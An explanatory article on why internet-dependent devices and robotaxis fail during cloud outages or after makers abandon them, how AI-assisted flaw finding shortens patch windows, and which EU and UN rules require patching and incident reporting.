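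Many household devices stopped working on October 20, 2025, because of a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports problems with Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers. Amazon blamed the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other.

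During an AWS outage, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and cooled beds woke up too hot, and at least one bed was stuck in an inclined position. The beds' temperature buttons worked only with an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* reports that service was back by 6 p.m. Eastern time, about 15 hours after the first signs of trouble.

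The remedy is local fallback, meaning a device can still perform its basic functions without the maker's servers. A bed can respond to a button on its side without a server. A Matter heater can accept commands from a hub in the same home while the internet is down, and it still checks the hub's certificate and access rights.

Those checks matter because an attacker can cause an outage on purpose. If a door lock accepted any nearby phone whenever its server was unreachable, a burglar could jam the connection and open the lock with their own phone.

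### Robotaxis that stopped together

A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped. Waymo said its cars could cross intersections where the lights were out but sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that a surge of requests delayed the replies.

A larger failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on March 31, 2026, when more than 100 driverless taxis operated by Baidu stopped on the city's roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that some people were trapped for nearly two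 hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

Police found no injuries and blamed a system failure. The Chinese column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It also says several cars behind them failed to avoid a collision. A lost connection fits one passenger's account of being told about a network fault, but Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to the Chinese finance site FintecDaily (2026).

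Human helpers are a poor backup for a failure that affects a whole fleet. If 100 cars stop at once and each of ten crews needs 15 minutes per car, the last passenger waits two and a half hours. The cars therefore need enough software on board to reach a safer place on their own. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require automated driving systems to handle a lost connection locally.

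China suspended robotaxi permits for several months after the incident and resumed them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In August, Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of Wuhan.

### Products whose makers move on

A maker can also shut down its servers permanently, whereas an outage is temporary. Katze began working on the Tegra X2 because Magic Leap had shut down the servers that its first headset needed for activation. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* gives other examples, including Spotify's Car Thing, a music player for cars that stopped working in 2024.

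Two cases from 2026 ended better for some owners. Belkin ended support for most of its Wemo smart plugs and switches in January, but models that owners had already connected to Apple's home system could keep working. Bose had planned to end online services for its SoundTouch speakers in February. After complaints, it postponed this to May and published technical information that lets other developers write software for the speakers.

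Secure boot stops attackers from replacing a device's software, but it also stops owners from installing other software to keep the device working after its maker abandons it. A maker could release a final update that lets the owner install other software after confirming it on the device. That would also make it easier for anyone holding the device to tamper with it. This risk seems reasonable for a headset, but probably not for a car's brake computer.

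### Less time to patch

An abandoned or slowly updated device becomes riskier as AI makes flaws easier to find. Shah's AI-assisted search of a carmaker's server is an example. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Neither result involved a car's controls, but cars share a lot of software with other devices. NCC Group's *Exploiting USB on a Tesla IVI with Raspberry Pi devices* (2026) found that Tesla's infotainment system was vulnerable to several Linux flaws that also affected phones.

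A patch can reveal a flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new software to find out what the maker repaired. If an attacker needs 60 days to do this and build an attack, and the last cars install the patch after 30 days, no car is exposed to that attack. If AI cuts the attacker's work to three days, the last cars are exposed for 27 days. A repair that takes 18 months, as Volkswagen's did by one count, is then far too slow. Makers can use the same AI tools to find flaws before they release software, but this does little for a car that no longer gets updates.

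### Duties to patch and report

In the European Union, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities after they sell a car, and to deal with them within a "reasonable timeframe". Carmakers must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes stolen cryptographic keys and leftover debug ports, so a carmaker can't ignore hardware attacks just because they require physical access.

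UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each type of car runs and tell users about updates. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rule may not help when an update installs correctly but causes trouble on the road.

The United States applies neither regulation. Its recall law instead requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. The Jeep's manufacturer reported its defect in one working day.

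For household devices, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and further details within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products that were already on sale.

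From December 11, 2027, makers of new products must also provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must protect a product's basic functions even after a security incident. It isn't yet clear how far regulators will apply that rule to a bed that overheats when its servers fail. The act doesn't require a maker to keep its online services running forever.

The act requires a robot vacuum's maker to warn authorities about an exploited flaw within a day. It excludes type-approved cars, and Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to report only once a year, unless events justify an earlier report. Other EU rules may require a carmaker to report a serious attack on its own servers sooner. The act probably covers a tracker or alarm added to a car later, as a separate product.
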